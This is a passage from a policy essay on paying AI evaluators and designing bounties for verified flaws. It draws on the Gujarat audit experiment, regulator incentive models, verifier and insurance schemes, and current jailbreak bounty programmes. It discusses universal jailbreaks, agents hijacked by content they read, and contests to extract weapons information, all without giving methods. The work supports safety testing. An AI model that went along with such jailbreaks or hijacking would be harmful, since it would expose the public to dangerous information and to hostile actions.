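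Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at plants under the new system when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, but call these numbers far from definitive. 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, reported that the Gujarat regulator was changing its rules in response.

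### What AI evaluation could copy, and what it lacks

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. A levy or a government budget could fund a fixed fee that covers the cost of the evaluators' work, and the developer would have no say in which evaluators received it.

Random assignment is harder in AI because there are few evaluators and they specialise. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all trained to take the same measurements. An organisation that studies the internal workings of AI models may be unable to judge a claim about biological weapons. A fund could choose at random among the evaluators qualified for each kind of claim, but if only three qualified, a developer could still try to win over all of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's books, which fits the two-year terms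 proposed above.

Back-checks require a measure that a second team can repeat. In Gujarat, two teams could test the same chimney with the same instruments and compare their readings with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A second team can check some claims about AI safeguards in a similar way, by repeating a jailbreak on the same version of the model and counting how often it works.

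There is no such measure for the claim that a model cannot help design a new weapon. A back-check by a second team could expose a false reassurance, but if neither team finds a dangerous ability, both may have missed it. Claims about a model's hidden motives are even harder to verify, because experts can disagree about what the same transcript shows.

If a fund paid evaluators for accuracy, and judged accuracy by agreement with a second team, evaluators could earn the bonus by all running the same standard tests and missing the same flaws. The scheme would also unfairly penalise an evaluator who found something the second team was not skilled enough to reproduce.

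Planted flaws would be a partial substitute. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a government institute could prepare ten copies of a system, each with a different known weakness, such as a filter that ignores one language. It would mix them with unaltered copies and count how many weaknesses the evaluator found. An evaluator who found eight of the ten would have shown some skill, but with so few trials the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The result would also apply only to the kinds of weakness the institute knew how to plant.

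Gujarat also had the advantage of a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants at greatest risk of this penalty were the ones that cleaned up. Honest evaluations of AI will change developers' behaviour much less if a bad result has no consequences for them.

### Paying regulators to catch developers, or to remain able to

Even a payer with no interest in protecting the developer can reward the wrong thing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators, the companies it licenses to check AI developers. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator a fee but withdraws it from any regulator that misses unsafe behaviour it should have found.

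In the model, the regulator moves first. It either spends 1 unit on good tools and staff, or spends nothing and detects nothing. Developers see this choice, then compete to be first with a new technology. Those who skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster. A regulator that has invested catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and then slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, both regulators and developers copy whichever strategies earn the most.

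The government offers 1.2 units per developer under either scheme. The table shows what regulators earn on average after paying for their skills.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty: skilled | Bounty: unskilled | Vigilant incentive: skilled | Vigilant incentive: unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the regulator is skilled | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

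The last row is the most important. Developers who can see that a regulator is skilled behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then stops investing in skill, and the developers become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a skilled regulator still has nobody to catch. Under the vigilant incentive, a skilled regulator keeps its fee when it deters unsafe behavior, and an unskilled one loses its fee when it misses unsafe developers. At these detection rates, investing in skill is worthwhile if the fee is above 1.

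Bova and colleagues found that bounties had almost no effect on regulators or developers where society would want developers to be safe but competition made them unsafe. Vigilant incentives made many regulators invest, but not all. This is partly because an unskilled regulator earns more than a skilled one if developers become safe whatever the regulator does, so standards slip until unsafe behaviour returns. If the fee is too generous, regulators keep slowing developers down even when the risk is too small to justify it.

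They also argue, on practical grounds, that bounties give regulators a reason to invent or exaggerate violations, especially when developers are behaving well, and antagonize people in the companies who want to improve safety. A rating system that brings regulators more business whenever they catch a violator would have the same effect. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) later presented the argument in terms of auditors.

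The result comes from a theoretical model and depends on developers being able to see how good their regulator is. That seems reasonable for an embedded evaluator, since the company knows who is in the building and which records they have requested. The vigilant incentive is also demanding because the government has to find out by other means that a regulator missed something, which again raises the problem that there is no measurable truth to check findings against.

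Much of the argument does not apply to one-off prizes for outsiders. With a prize, the developer makes its claim first, and then an unknown number of people decide whether to test it. Because the developer does not know who the testers are, it cannot choose to behave safely only when they are skilled. Testers also do not need the prize to fund a permanent team. A university researcher, for example, has a salary and can use the same skills on another developer's model if the first turns out to be sound.

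Prizes give testers less reason to test as developers become more truthful. Suppose a test costs $5,000, the prize for a successful challenge is $50,000, and the test has a 30% chance of exposing a false claim. Testing a false claim then earns $15,000 on average, so, leaving aside reputation and legal risk, the test is worth running only if more than a third of such claims are false. If fewer were false, testers would lose interest and developers could become less careful. A larger prize would lower the threshold but not to zero, and a team funded only by prizes would have no income in a year when every claim was true.

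It therefore makes sense to pay evaluators for maintaining their ability to detect flaws and to pay outsiders for finding them. The flaws outsiders find would also provide some of the information needed for vigilant incentives. A fund could pay an evaluator $200,000 but hold back $50,000 of it for a year. The evaluator would lose the $50,000 if a verified challenge exposed a flaw that it had agreed to look for and had the access to find. Because this would give the evaluator a motive to dispute the challenge, it could not take part in the judging.

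### Verifiers that developers choose

American lawmakers have been considering a system in which AI developers would hire their own private regulators, called independent verification organisations. A state would license these organisations to certify developers. The state would set the outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of serious cyberattacks, and the verifier would write detailed standards and check whether a developer meets them. In several versions, certified developers would receive some protection in lawsuits.

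In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues for a system in which several private bodies supervise AI companies, and government authorises and oversees those bodies. He argues that AI changes too quickly for a central regulator. For instance, many legal thresholds for advanced models were written before developers began training models to reason at length, and would have missed those models even though they were among the most capable. The private bodies could try different standards and methods. They would supervise the whole company, including its internal practices.

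Joining would be voluntary. In return for meeting a higher standard of care, the developer would gain protection from tort liability (the duty to compensate people it harms) when customers misuse its models. Ball would leave other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, in force. He says his proposal includes safeguards against verifiers competing by lowering their standards. He was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation, though he writes that the views are his own.

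*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. That arrangement failed in Gujarat. Proponents could answer that a lenient verifier would lose its reputation and then its customers. A little evidence supports them, since Duflo and colleagues cite related work in which auditors known for accuracy could charge somewhat more even under Gujarat's old system. But that premium was not enough to stop widespread false reporting.

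Legal protection worsens the conflict because it makes a certificate valuable to the developer even if nobody believes it. In a hypothetical example, protection would save a developer $24 million a year. A strict verifier charges $2 million and certifies half its applicants, while a lenient one charges $5 million and certifies 95%. The developer expects to gain $10 million from the strict verifier (0.5 × $24 million − $2 million) and $17.8 million from the lenient one (0.95 × $24 million − $5 million), so it would choose the lenient one despite paying more than twice as much for a less informative check.

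The protection could also keep evidence from coming out. People who sue a developer can often make it hand over internal documents, and fewer successful lawsuits would mean fewer such disclosures. A law could limit this loss by suspending the protection when a panel upholds a challenge to a claim behind the certificate. Outsiders could then correct a verifier's mistake, and the developer would have a reason to prefer a verifier that makes few mistakes.

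The legal effect of a certificate differs between the American proposals:

- **California.** The version of SB 813 that AI Frontiers describes would have given developers a shield from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general.
- **Connecticut.** A law enacted in 2026 creates a pilot lasting several years, in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.
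- **Congress.** The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers.

Compulsory audits with reports to government would stop careless developers from opting out. But under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still hire their own verifiers. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers makes each one easier for the state to supervise, though it also makes developers and verifiers more dependent on each other.

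The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these. The companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. It also doesn't specify the form of the reviews, so a company could hire an auditor on terms much like a Gujarati factory's and still claim to have honoured the accord.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

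The alternative in the AI Frontiers essay is compulsory liability insurance. Developers would still choose the insurer that assesses them, but the insurer would lose its own money if it were too lenient.

Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays $1 billion after a major cyberattack, and its inspectors put the chance of one at 1% a year. The expected cost is $10 million a year, which the insurer would build into the premium. If the inspectors have overlooked a weakness and the true chance is 3%, the insurer is undercharging by $20 million a year. Unlike a verifier, which would keep its fee after the same mistake, the insurer has a good reason to hire better inspectors, and even to pay outsiders to attack the model before it sets the price.

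This incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. If an attack caused $50 billion in damage, an insurer with a $1 billion policy would pay 2% of the loss and would have little reason to care about the rest. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and AI has few relevant ones. They might therefore charge all developers a similar premium, which would not reward careful ones, or exclude the risks that worry the public most. An insurer also has little reason to publish what its inspectors find, since the findings help it compete.

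Insurance also conflicts with the legal protection that verifiers would offer. An insurer pays only when its customer would otherwise have to, so a developer who cannot be sued for misuse does not need insurance against such claims. A state that wants insurers to inspect AI companies therefore has to keep those companies liable for misuse.

### Who funds today's evaluators

Evaluators that take no fees from developers can still have ties to them. Donations provide most of METR's funding, from foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among others, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part. METR has accepted no money from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free computing. It now also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier policy in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*,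 saying METR was open to gifts from such employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

Other research organisations accept more industry funding. Epoch AI's *Support us* page says that most of its income comes from grants and donations, but that it also receives money from organisations that work on AI or are affected by it, including large companies such as Google. Epoch also created a leading mathematics benchmark with OpenAI, so people who use its results have reason to examine its ties to both companies.

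In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that indirect ties undermine the independence of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Many of the charities are part of the effective altruism movement, which has given heavily to work on AI risk. He asks whether the public would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to assess oil companies if it had similar links to BP and Shell.

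The links he describes could reduce trust, but they do not show that any donor or former employer changed a finding. They could also bias evaluators in either direction. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a mild report, while a donor who believes that AI could destroy humanity might prefer an alarming one. Bak-Coleman also has a view in this dispute, since he calls such predictions "crank claims".

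People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard terms for evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) then criticised those terms in detail. AEF-1 covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left such a job or are discussing one. Bak-Coleman compares this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

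One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. A member of the team was talking to Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded that nobody was working for the company at the same time. That answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures page, so METR did not conceal the talks. The example is still serious, because the prospect of a salary from Anthropic could influence someone at least as much as a past salary would.

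He also found that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI because of it. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

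These gaps would be easy to close. Evaluators could disclose any jobs, consulting work or job talks with AI companies in the previous four years, and any large stakes they know their main donors hold in such companies. Excluding everyone with such a history would rule out many of the people who understand these systems, because they learned about them at the companies that build them. A better rule would keep anyone who is negotiating for a job with a developer off the team that assesses it, and let former employees take part if readers can see when they left and whether they still own shares.

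## Setting prizes for verified flaws

A bounty can reach people whom no fund would think to hire, because its sponsor doesn't need to know they exist. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the best performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at getting past models' safeguards. The sponsor does have to decide what it will pay for, how much it will pay, who may enter, who judges the entries, and whether one finder or every finder gets the money.

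### What developers pay for now

AI developers first paid outsiders to find ordinary security holes rather than failures of a model's safeguards. In 2023 OpenAI offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but asked researchers to report model safety issues on a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for model flaws.

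OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened that same month, for ChatGPT's agent only. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) in April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these rounds into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty mainly covers AI agents that attackers can trick into harmful actions. It pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

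| Programme | What earns a payment | Amount | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology bounty (2025) | One prompt that gets answers to all ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 to the first; $10,000 to the first team that needs several prompts | Vetted applicants and invited testers |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology bounty (April 2026) | One prompt that gets answers to all five biological questions, in the Codex desktop app only | $25,000 to the first, raised to $50,000 in July | Vetted applicants and invited testers |
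| OpenAI, continuing biology bounty (July 2026) | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biological challenge on GPT-5.6 or a later model | $50,000 | Vetted applicants |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty (terms of March 2026) | A new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information | Up to $35,000 each | Vetted applicants |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account controls; ordinary jailbreaks excluded | Up to $7,500 | The public |
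| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme (2026) | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | Nothing | The public |
| Gray Swan, agent contest (October 2026) | Hijacking an agent through content that it reads | $300,000 in total | The public |

The biology bounties also require a confidentiality agreement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google told researchers that fixing such flaws takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

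### Choosing the scope and the winning result

A sponsor can write precise criteria for awarding the prize or leave the decision to a panel. Precise criteria help skilled people judge whether an attempt is worth weeks of their time, but they exclude any flaw the sponsor did not think of.

The number of questions strongly affects how hard a prize is to win. If a method works on each question 80% of the time and the results are independent, it would clear ten questions in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰) and five in about 33% (0.8⁵). OpenAI may therefore have made its prize easier to win when it went from ten questions to five, unless the new questions were harder. Anthropic shows its questions to everyone it accepts, so an entrant could tune a method to them. Hidden tasks like those in the claim about Model M would prevent this.

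A narrow scope also limits what an unclaimed prize shows. The GPT-5.5 bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, so someone who broke the same model's safeguards in ChatGPT would have won nothing. If nobody claimed that prize, ChatGPT customers would have learned little about the product they use.

OpenAI (2026) requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least 50% of the time. This spares its engineers from investigating chance failures, but it excludes some serious flaws. An attack that works one time in ten would fail the test, yet a malicious web page using it would hijack about 100 agents if it reached those of 1,000 people. A sponsor could base the threshold on expected harm and ask for enough attempts to show that the success rate is above zero.

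Prize criteria are best copied from the safety claim. The hypothetical claim about Model M was that no method would work on 8 of 10 hidden tasks. If the developer's bounty paid only for 10 out of 10, a tester who succeeded on 9 would refute the claim but have no right to the prize. OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion, but entrants can't count on them.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has suggested addressing narrow scope by letting testers propose kinds of flaw to look for. The sponsor decides before the work starts whether it would pay for a demonstration and how much. The tester gets a firm offer, and the sponsor hears about risks it had not listed. This requires someone to read the proposals, and a developer could turn down the embarrassing ones, so it works better when the developer is not the sponsor.

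The British government's advice also begins with scope. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), adapts software security practice to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies want a clearly defined scope so that participants know what counts as success. They also want developers to review their own safeguards and address the weaknesses they find before launching a programme. Otherwise a developer pays outsiders to report weaknesses it already knows about. The agencies left open what incentives participants need.

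### How large a prize has to be

Suppose that each entrant has a 10% chance of finding a flaw and spends $2,000 on the attempt, and that one prize goes to the first finder. If n people enter, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Everyone is equally likely to be first, so entering pays as long as

prize × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / n > $2,000

With a prize of $25,000, each of five entrants wins $2,048 on average. A sixth would lower that to $1,952, too little to justify entering, so only five enter and there is a 41% chance that someone finds the flaw. Increasing the prize by 40%, to $35,000, raises the number of entrants to 13 and nearly doubles the chance of discovery, to 75%.

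The calculation assumes that one entrant's failure reveals nothing about the next entrant's chances. This is rarely true, because the safeguard may have no flaw that any of them could find. The right-hand columns of the table assume a 50% chance that there is no such flaw. If there is one, each entrant has a 20% chance of finding it, so an entrant's chance before starting is still 10%.

| Prize for the first finder | Entrants, independent chances | Chance of discovery | Entrants, flaw may not exist | Chance of discovery |
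|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| $25,000 | 5 | 41% | 3 | 24% |
| $35,000 | 13 | 75% | 6 | 37% |
| $50,000 | 22 | 90% | 11 | 46% |

Fewer people enter in the second case because, when a flaw exists, several of them are likely to find it and only one gets paid. The chance of discovery can't exceed 50% however large the prize is, but a sponsor who sees 11 people fail has good reason to believe that the flaw is absent or very hard to find.

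The result also depends on how much entrants trust the developer to judge findings fairly. If they expect it to reject one valid finding in five, a $25,000 prize is worth only $20,000 to them and nobody enters. The $35,000 prize would attract 7 people instead of 13. Anthropic pays "up to" $35,000 on a sliding scale, based on an internal rubric and at its own discretion, so entrants have to discount that figure for the chance of a partial payment as well as the chance of rejection.

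Cutting entrants' costs has the same effect as raising the prize. If the attempt cost $1,000 instead of $2,000, the $25,000 prize would support 22 people, as many as a $50,000 prize does now. The free model access in Anthropic's programme may therefore attract more entrants than a somewhat larger bounty would.

If finding the flaw would spare the public $2 million in harm, as in the earlier example of a small team, each further entrant is worth having until the added chance of discovery is worth less than $2,000. If entrants' chances of finding the flaw are independent, that happens after 44 entrants, so the sponsor should offer a prize of about $89,000, which would attract exactly that many. No current jailbreak bounty is that large.

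However, larger prizes do little to attract testers if few people have the necessary skills. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the number of people both able and willing to attack leading models has fallen, because attacking agents takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. If only six people can do the work, raising the prize from $35,000 to $50,000 mostly pays the same six people more. Gray Swan is trying to increase the number of testers by offering exercises for beginners, training certificates and invitations to paid work.

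### Paying the first finder or every finder

If a sponsor pays $25,000 to every finder, each entrant expects to win $2,500 no matter how many others take part, so entering is always worth the $2,000 cost. With 22 entrants, the sponsor would expect to pay $55,000. A single $50,000 prize also attracts 22 entrants, but the sponsor would expect to pay about $45,000 and could never owe more than $50,000. A sponsor with a fixed budget therefore has reason to prefer a single prize.

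The single prize produces less information, though, because once somebody has won, nobody has a reason to look for a second flaw. It also encourages people to rush, because someone who has spent three weeks on a careful test can lose to a faster rival by an hour. Splitting a fixed sum equally among all who succeed by a deadline would remove the race without changing anyone's expected winnings, because every entrant is equally likely to succeed.

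If a developer pays every finder, a tester with a working method could give it to ten friends, who would each submit it. Anthropic avoids this by paying for each *novel* universal jailbreak, so two people with different methods can both win, while a copy earns nothing. Its terms don't explain how different a method has to be to count as novel, and a developer that wants to save money can always claim that a new method resembles an earlier one.

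Testers in ordinary security work also face the problem of two people independently finding the same flaw. In its security bounty, OpenAI promised credit only to the first person to report a unique flaw, and only if the report led to a change in code or configuration. An independent tester who reports the flaw second gets no credit, and the first may get none if the company decides not to fix it.

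Independent duplicate reports are useful evidence. If three of twenty testers find the same flaw within a week, attackers can probably find it too, so repairing it is more urgent. A sponsor could pay the full prize for the first report of each distinct method and a smaller sum, such as $2,000, to anyone who independently reports the same method before the first report becomes known. The smaller sum would roughly cover a tester's costs but leave little profit in sharing a method with other testers. The sponsor should also publish a dated fingerprint of each accepted report (a short code computed from the text, which doesn't reveal it) so that it can later prove that an earlier report existed.

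### What the programmes have found

Anthropic has published some of the fullest results, which come from two tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters its current bounty covers. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours in 2024 trying to win up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In a week-long public contest in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break a newer version. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

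These figures don't fit the entry calculation well. If each of the 183 people had an independent 10% chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. Their real chance was probably below 2%, which made a $15,000 prize worth less than $300 to a typical entrant who put in 16 hours. Either most of them greatly overestimated their chances, or they had other reasons to take part. The 10% figure is more plausible for a small group of invited experts than for an open contest.

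Surveys of security researchers also suggest that money is not their main motive. Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a think tank, noted in a 2023 study that HackerOne users repeatedly ranked learning new skills above payment as a reason to take part. He recommends leaderboards, feedback, community events and routes into jobs, and doubts that occasional prizes alone can keep people involved.

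The other results are less substantial. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 each, paid in credits for its models. One researcher told Levermore that none of the entries gave OpenAI's researchers a valuable new insight, and blamed mistakes in the contest's design. OpenAI's staff had spent about two working days choosing the criteria. The researcher would ask future entrants for a set of examples of the same problem, because a single odd answer shows very little.

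Quinn reported that the Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded two findings, at an average of $500, a few days after it opened in March 2026, which is too soon to judge it. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws in about three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, and its average payment over three recent months was about $591. The largest advertised sums are therefore a poor guide to what a typical finder earns.

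OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounties do not give the number of entrants, the hours they spent or any prizes paid for earlier rounds. In its July 2026 notice, OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000 without stating whether anyone had won the previous $25,000 prize. Without these figures, an unclaimed prize could mean that 200 experts failed to break the safeguards or that three people tried for an afternoon. Every programme should publish the number of active entrants, their estimated hours, the number of valid findings and the total paid, none of which would help an attacker.

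### Prizes set by a third party

Levermore made an early case for having someone other than the developer set the prize. He reviewed other bounty programmes and interviewed eleven people, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and HackerOne, then compared three designs.

He preferred a design in which an independent organisation defines dangerous abilities and pays anyone who shows that a public model has them. Prizes would run from $1,000 to $1 million, though he expected nobody to win the largest. He estimated that a trial would need $500,000 in prizes and four months of staff time. In the second design, a developer's panel would judge a wide range of submissions and award about $50,000 in small prizes. In the third, a third party would vet about 20 trusted testers and bring them in for a week to attack a developer's unreleased system, at a cost of around $260,000.

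Levermore's main argument for an outside sponsor was that safety is a public good. A developer pays the whole cost of a bounty but gets only part of the benefit, so it will run fewer bounties than society needs. An outside sponsor can also publish findings that a developer would prefer to keep quiet. However, the developer may see an outside bounty as hostile and could ban the entrants, and a sponsor that words the criteria badly will attract few good testers. He therefore advised working with developers first, and going ahead without them only if they refused for reasons other than reasonable safety concerns.

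The study's evidence on cost is weaker than its argument. Levermore divided HackerOne's yearly payments by its registered users to estimate that bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. But registering takes a few minutes, and he reports that under 1% of accounts have ever earned a cash prize. HackerOne had about a million accounts in 2021 and had paid out over $230 million by 2022. If fewer than 10,000 accounts shared that sum, each earned more than $23,000 on average. So $50 per participant is enough to attract registrations, but probably too little to pay for skilled work.

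He also expected AI bounties to work less well than software bounties, because a company can often patch a software bug quickly and see that the payment was worthwhile. He thought many flaws in models would have to be fixed in a later version.

Developers have since adopted something like the third design for biology, with vetted entrants and confidential results, but they run and judge the programmes themselves. Gray Swan's contests, which began in September 2024, are closer to the first design and test several developers' models on one platform. Its October 2026 contest offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Professional Security reported that the AI Security Institute helped to judge an earlier Gray Swan challenge, so independent judging is also possible. But developers still provide the money, and Gray Swan sells them testing services, so it has a reason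 to avoid contests they would hate.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further, proposing a third-party organisation that would accept reports all year, grade them by one public standard, and pay bounties from money that developers contribute. They argue that developers currently grade reports by rubrics that testers can't see, and have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. Until such an organisation exists, they want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could override the expert only if its leadership signed off, and the override would appear in published statistics.

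Both writers have a stake in this. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply when he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. Even so, the programmes' own terms support most of their diagnosis. The proposal's weak point is its voluntary funding, so the compulsory levy that could fund evaluators should also pay for prizes. Those prizes would cover flaws in models whose developers offer no bounty.

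### Sorting good reports from bad ones

Open bounties attract bad reports, and AI has made those much easier to write. The software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute also warn that sorting and managing reports can be a heavy burden for a developer, and that a developer needs good basic security practices before inviting reports.

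A hypothetical programme receives 1,000 reports, of which ten are valid. If a specialist who costs $100 an hour needs an hour to check each report, checking them all costs $100,000, or $10,000 per valid report. A sponsor that pays an average of $5,000 per flaw would then spend twice as much on checking reports as on prizes.

Vetting entrants reduces the volume, but it would also have kept out the lawyer from Melbourne until he had a record to show. For jailbreaks, a better filter is to automate much of the checking. The entrant submits the method in a fixed format, a program runs it 20 times on the version in question, and a specialist reads only the answers from methods that got past the safeguard. The British advice is similarly to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each conversation a unique ID. Automated checking works less well for agents, whose failures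 may depend on a long chain of events in a simulated office or website.

Sponsors can also reward quality. OpenAI's security bounty now adds 15% for a reliable demonstration of the flaw. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes a further bonus that rises through five loyalty levels. The quality bonus makes sense for safety claims as well, but the loyalty bonus is riskier because a tester who hopes to reach the next level has a reason not to dispute a rejected report.

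### When a flaw is worth more to someone else

Developers pay far less for safety flaws than for security flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top reward in its security bounty to $172,000, including bonuses. That is about 23 times the $7,500 it had set for safety flaws in March. Even security researchers had complained before the increase. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* noted that one team had received only $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read private chats. Under the new scale, OpenAI's example of a one-click account takeover would earn $51,577 instead of $6,500.

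A criminal might pay more than any of these sums for a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without well-paid, legitimate ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may sell one on a black market.

A sponsor doesn't have to match the price criminals would pay, however. Most testers would never sell to criminals, and one who would might sell the method and claim the bounty too. More often, a bounty competes with publishing the flaw for free, which brings a tester attention and perhaps a job. The bounty has to make up for that lost recognition, and a public acknowledgement or an early publication date may do this for less money than a larger payment. Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing but requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing. If it attracts good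 reports, that would suggest that some testers value the right to publish more than the money.

Higher prizes are most useful for flaws that take experts weeks to find, because those experts can sell their time elsewhere. Someone who earns $150 an hour gives up $24,000 by spending four weeks on an attempt. With a 10% chance of success, they would need a prize above $240,000, even if no one else were competing for it. A sponsor would do better to pay part of that person's costs in advance. A $12,000 grant would halve the prize they need.

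### Keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading

A contest to extract weapons information gives people a reason to obtain the very information the safeguard is meant to protect. Hjalmar Wijk, then at METR's predecessor, told Levermore he worried that entrants might share methods others could use. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, replied that well-resourced attackers will probably find a dangerous flaw anyway, and that a bounty makes it more likely that well-meaning people find it first. He also thought it exceptionally rare for people to learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime.

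Rice knows the field well, but his company sells bounty programmes and his evidence comes from software. His argument is strongest when the developer can fix a flaw soon after it is reported. If the fix must wait for the next model, every extra person who knows the method adds to the danger for months. Levermore thought the risks might outweigh the benefits as models became more capable, and recommended that organisers review this every year.

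A sponsor's grading rule can make the problem worse. Anthropic's sliding scale pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. This is a sensible measure of severity, but it also rewards entrants for extracting as much dangerous biology as possible. A safer rule would pay entrants for showing that their method gets past the safeguard on a few sample questions. The judge would then run the method on the dangerous questions in a secure facility and set the size of the prize from those answers, which the entrant would never see.

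Gray Swan already separates its contests by risk. Its public contests use only models with safeguards in place, inside simulated environments that the company has tested for ways to escape. It reserves models without safeguards for private contests with vetted entrants. Its rules also require a human to direct every participating AI agent, and it bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

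For cyberattacks and hijacked agents, those precautions probably make public prizes worth the risk, since the simulated targets belong to nobody and attackers can learn the same skills in many other ways. The danger of biological weapons justifies a closed list of entrants. An organiser can widen that list by letting newcomers qualify by getting answers to harmless questions that the same filters block, which tests their skill without giving them anything dangerous.

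## Giving the first successful challenger an exclusive right

First-challenger exclusivity is a right that only the first successful challenger receives, and it lets a sponsor reward challengers without funding a prize. The best-known example is in the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which the US Congress passed partly to encourage generic drug makers to challenge weak patents. The first company to challenge a drug's patents can earn 180 days in which no other generic maker may compete with it, and its reward is the profit it makes in that period.

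### How the Hatch-Waxman Act works

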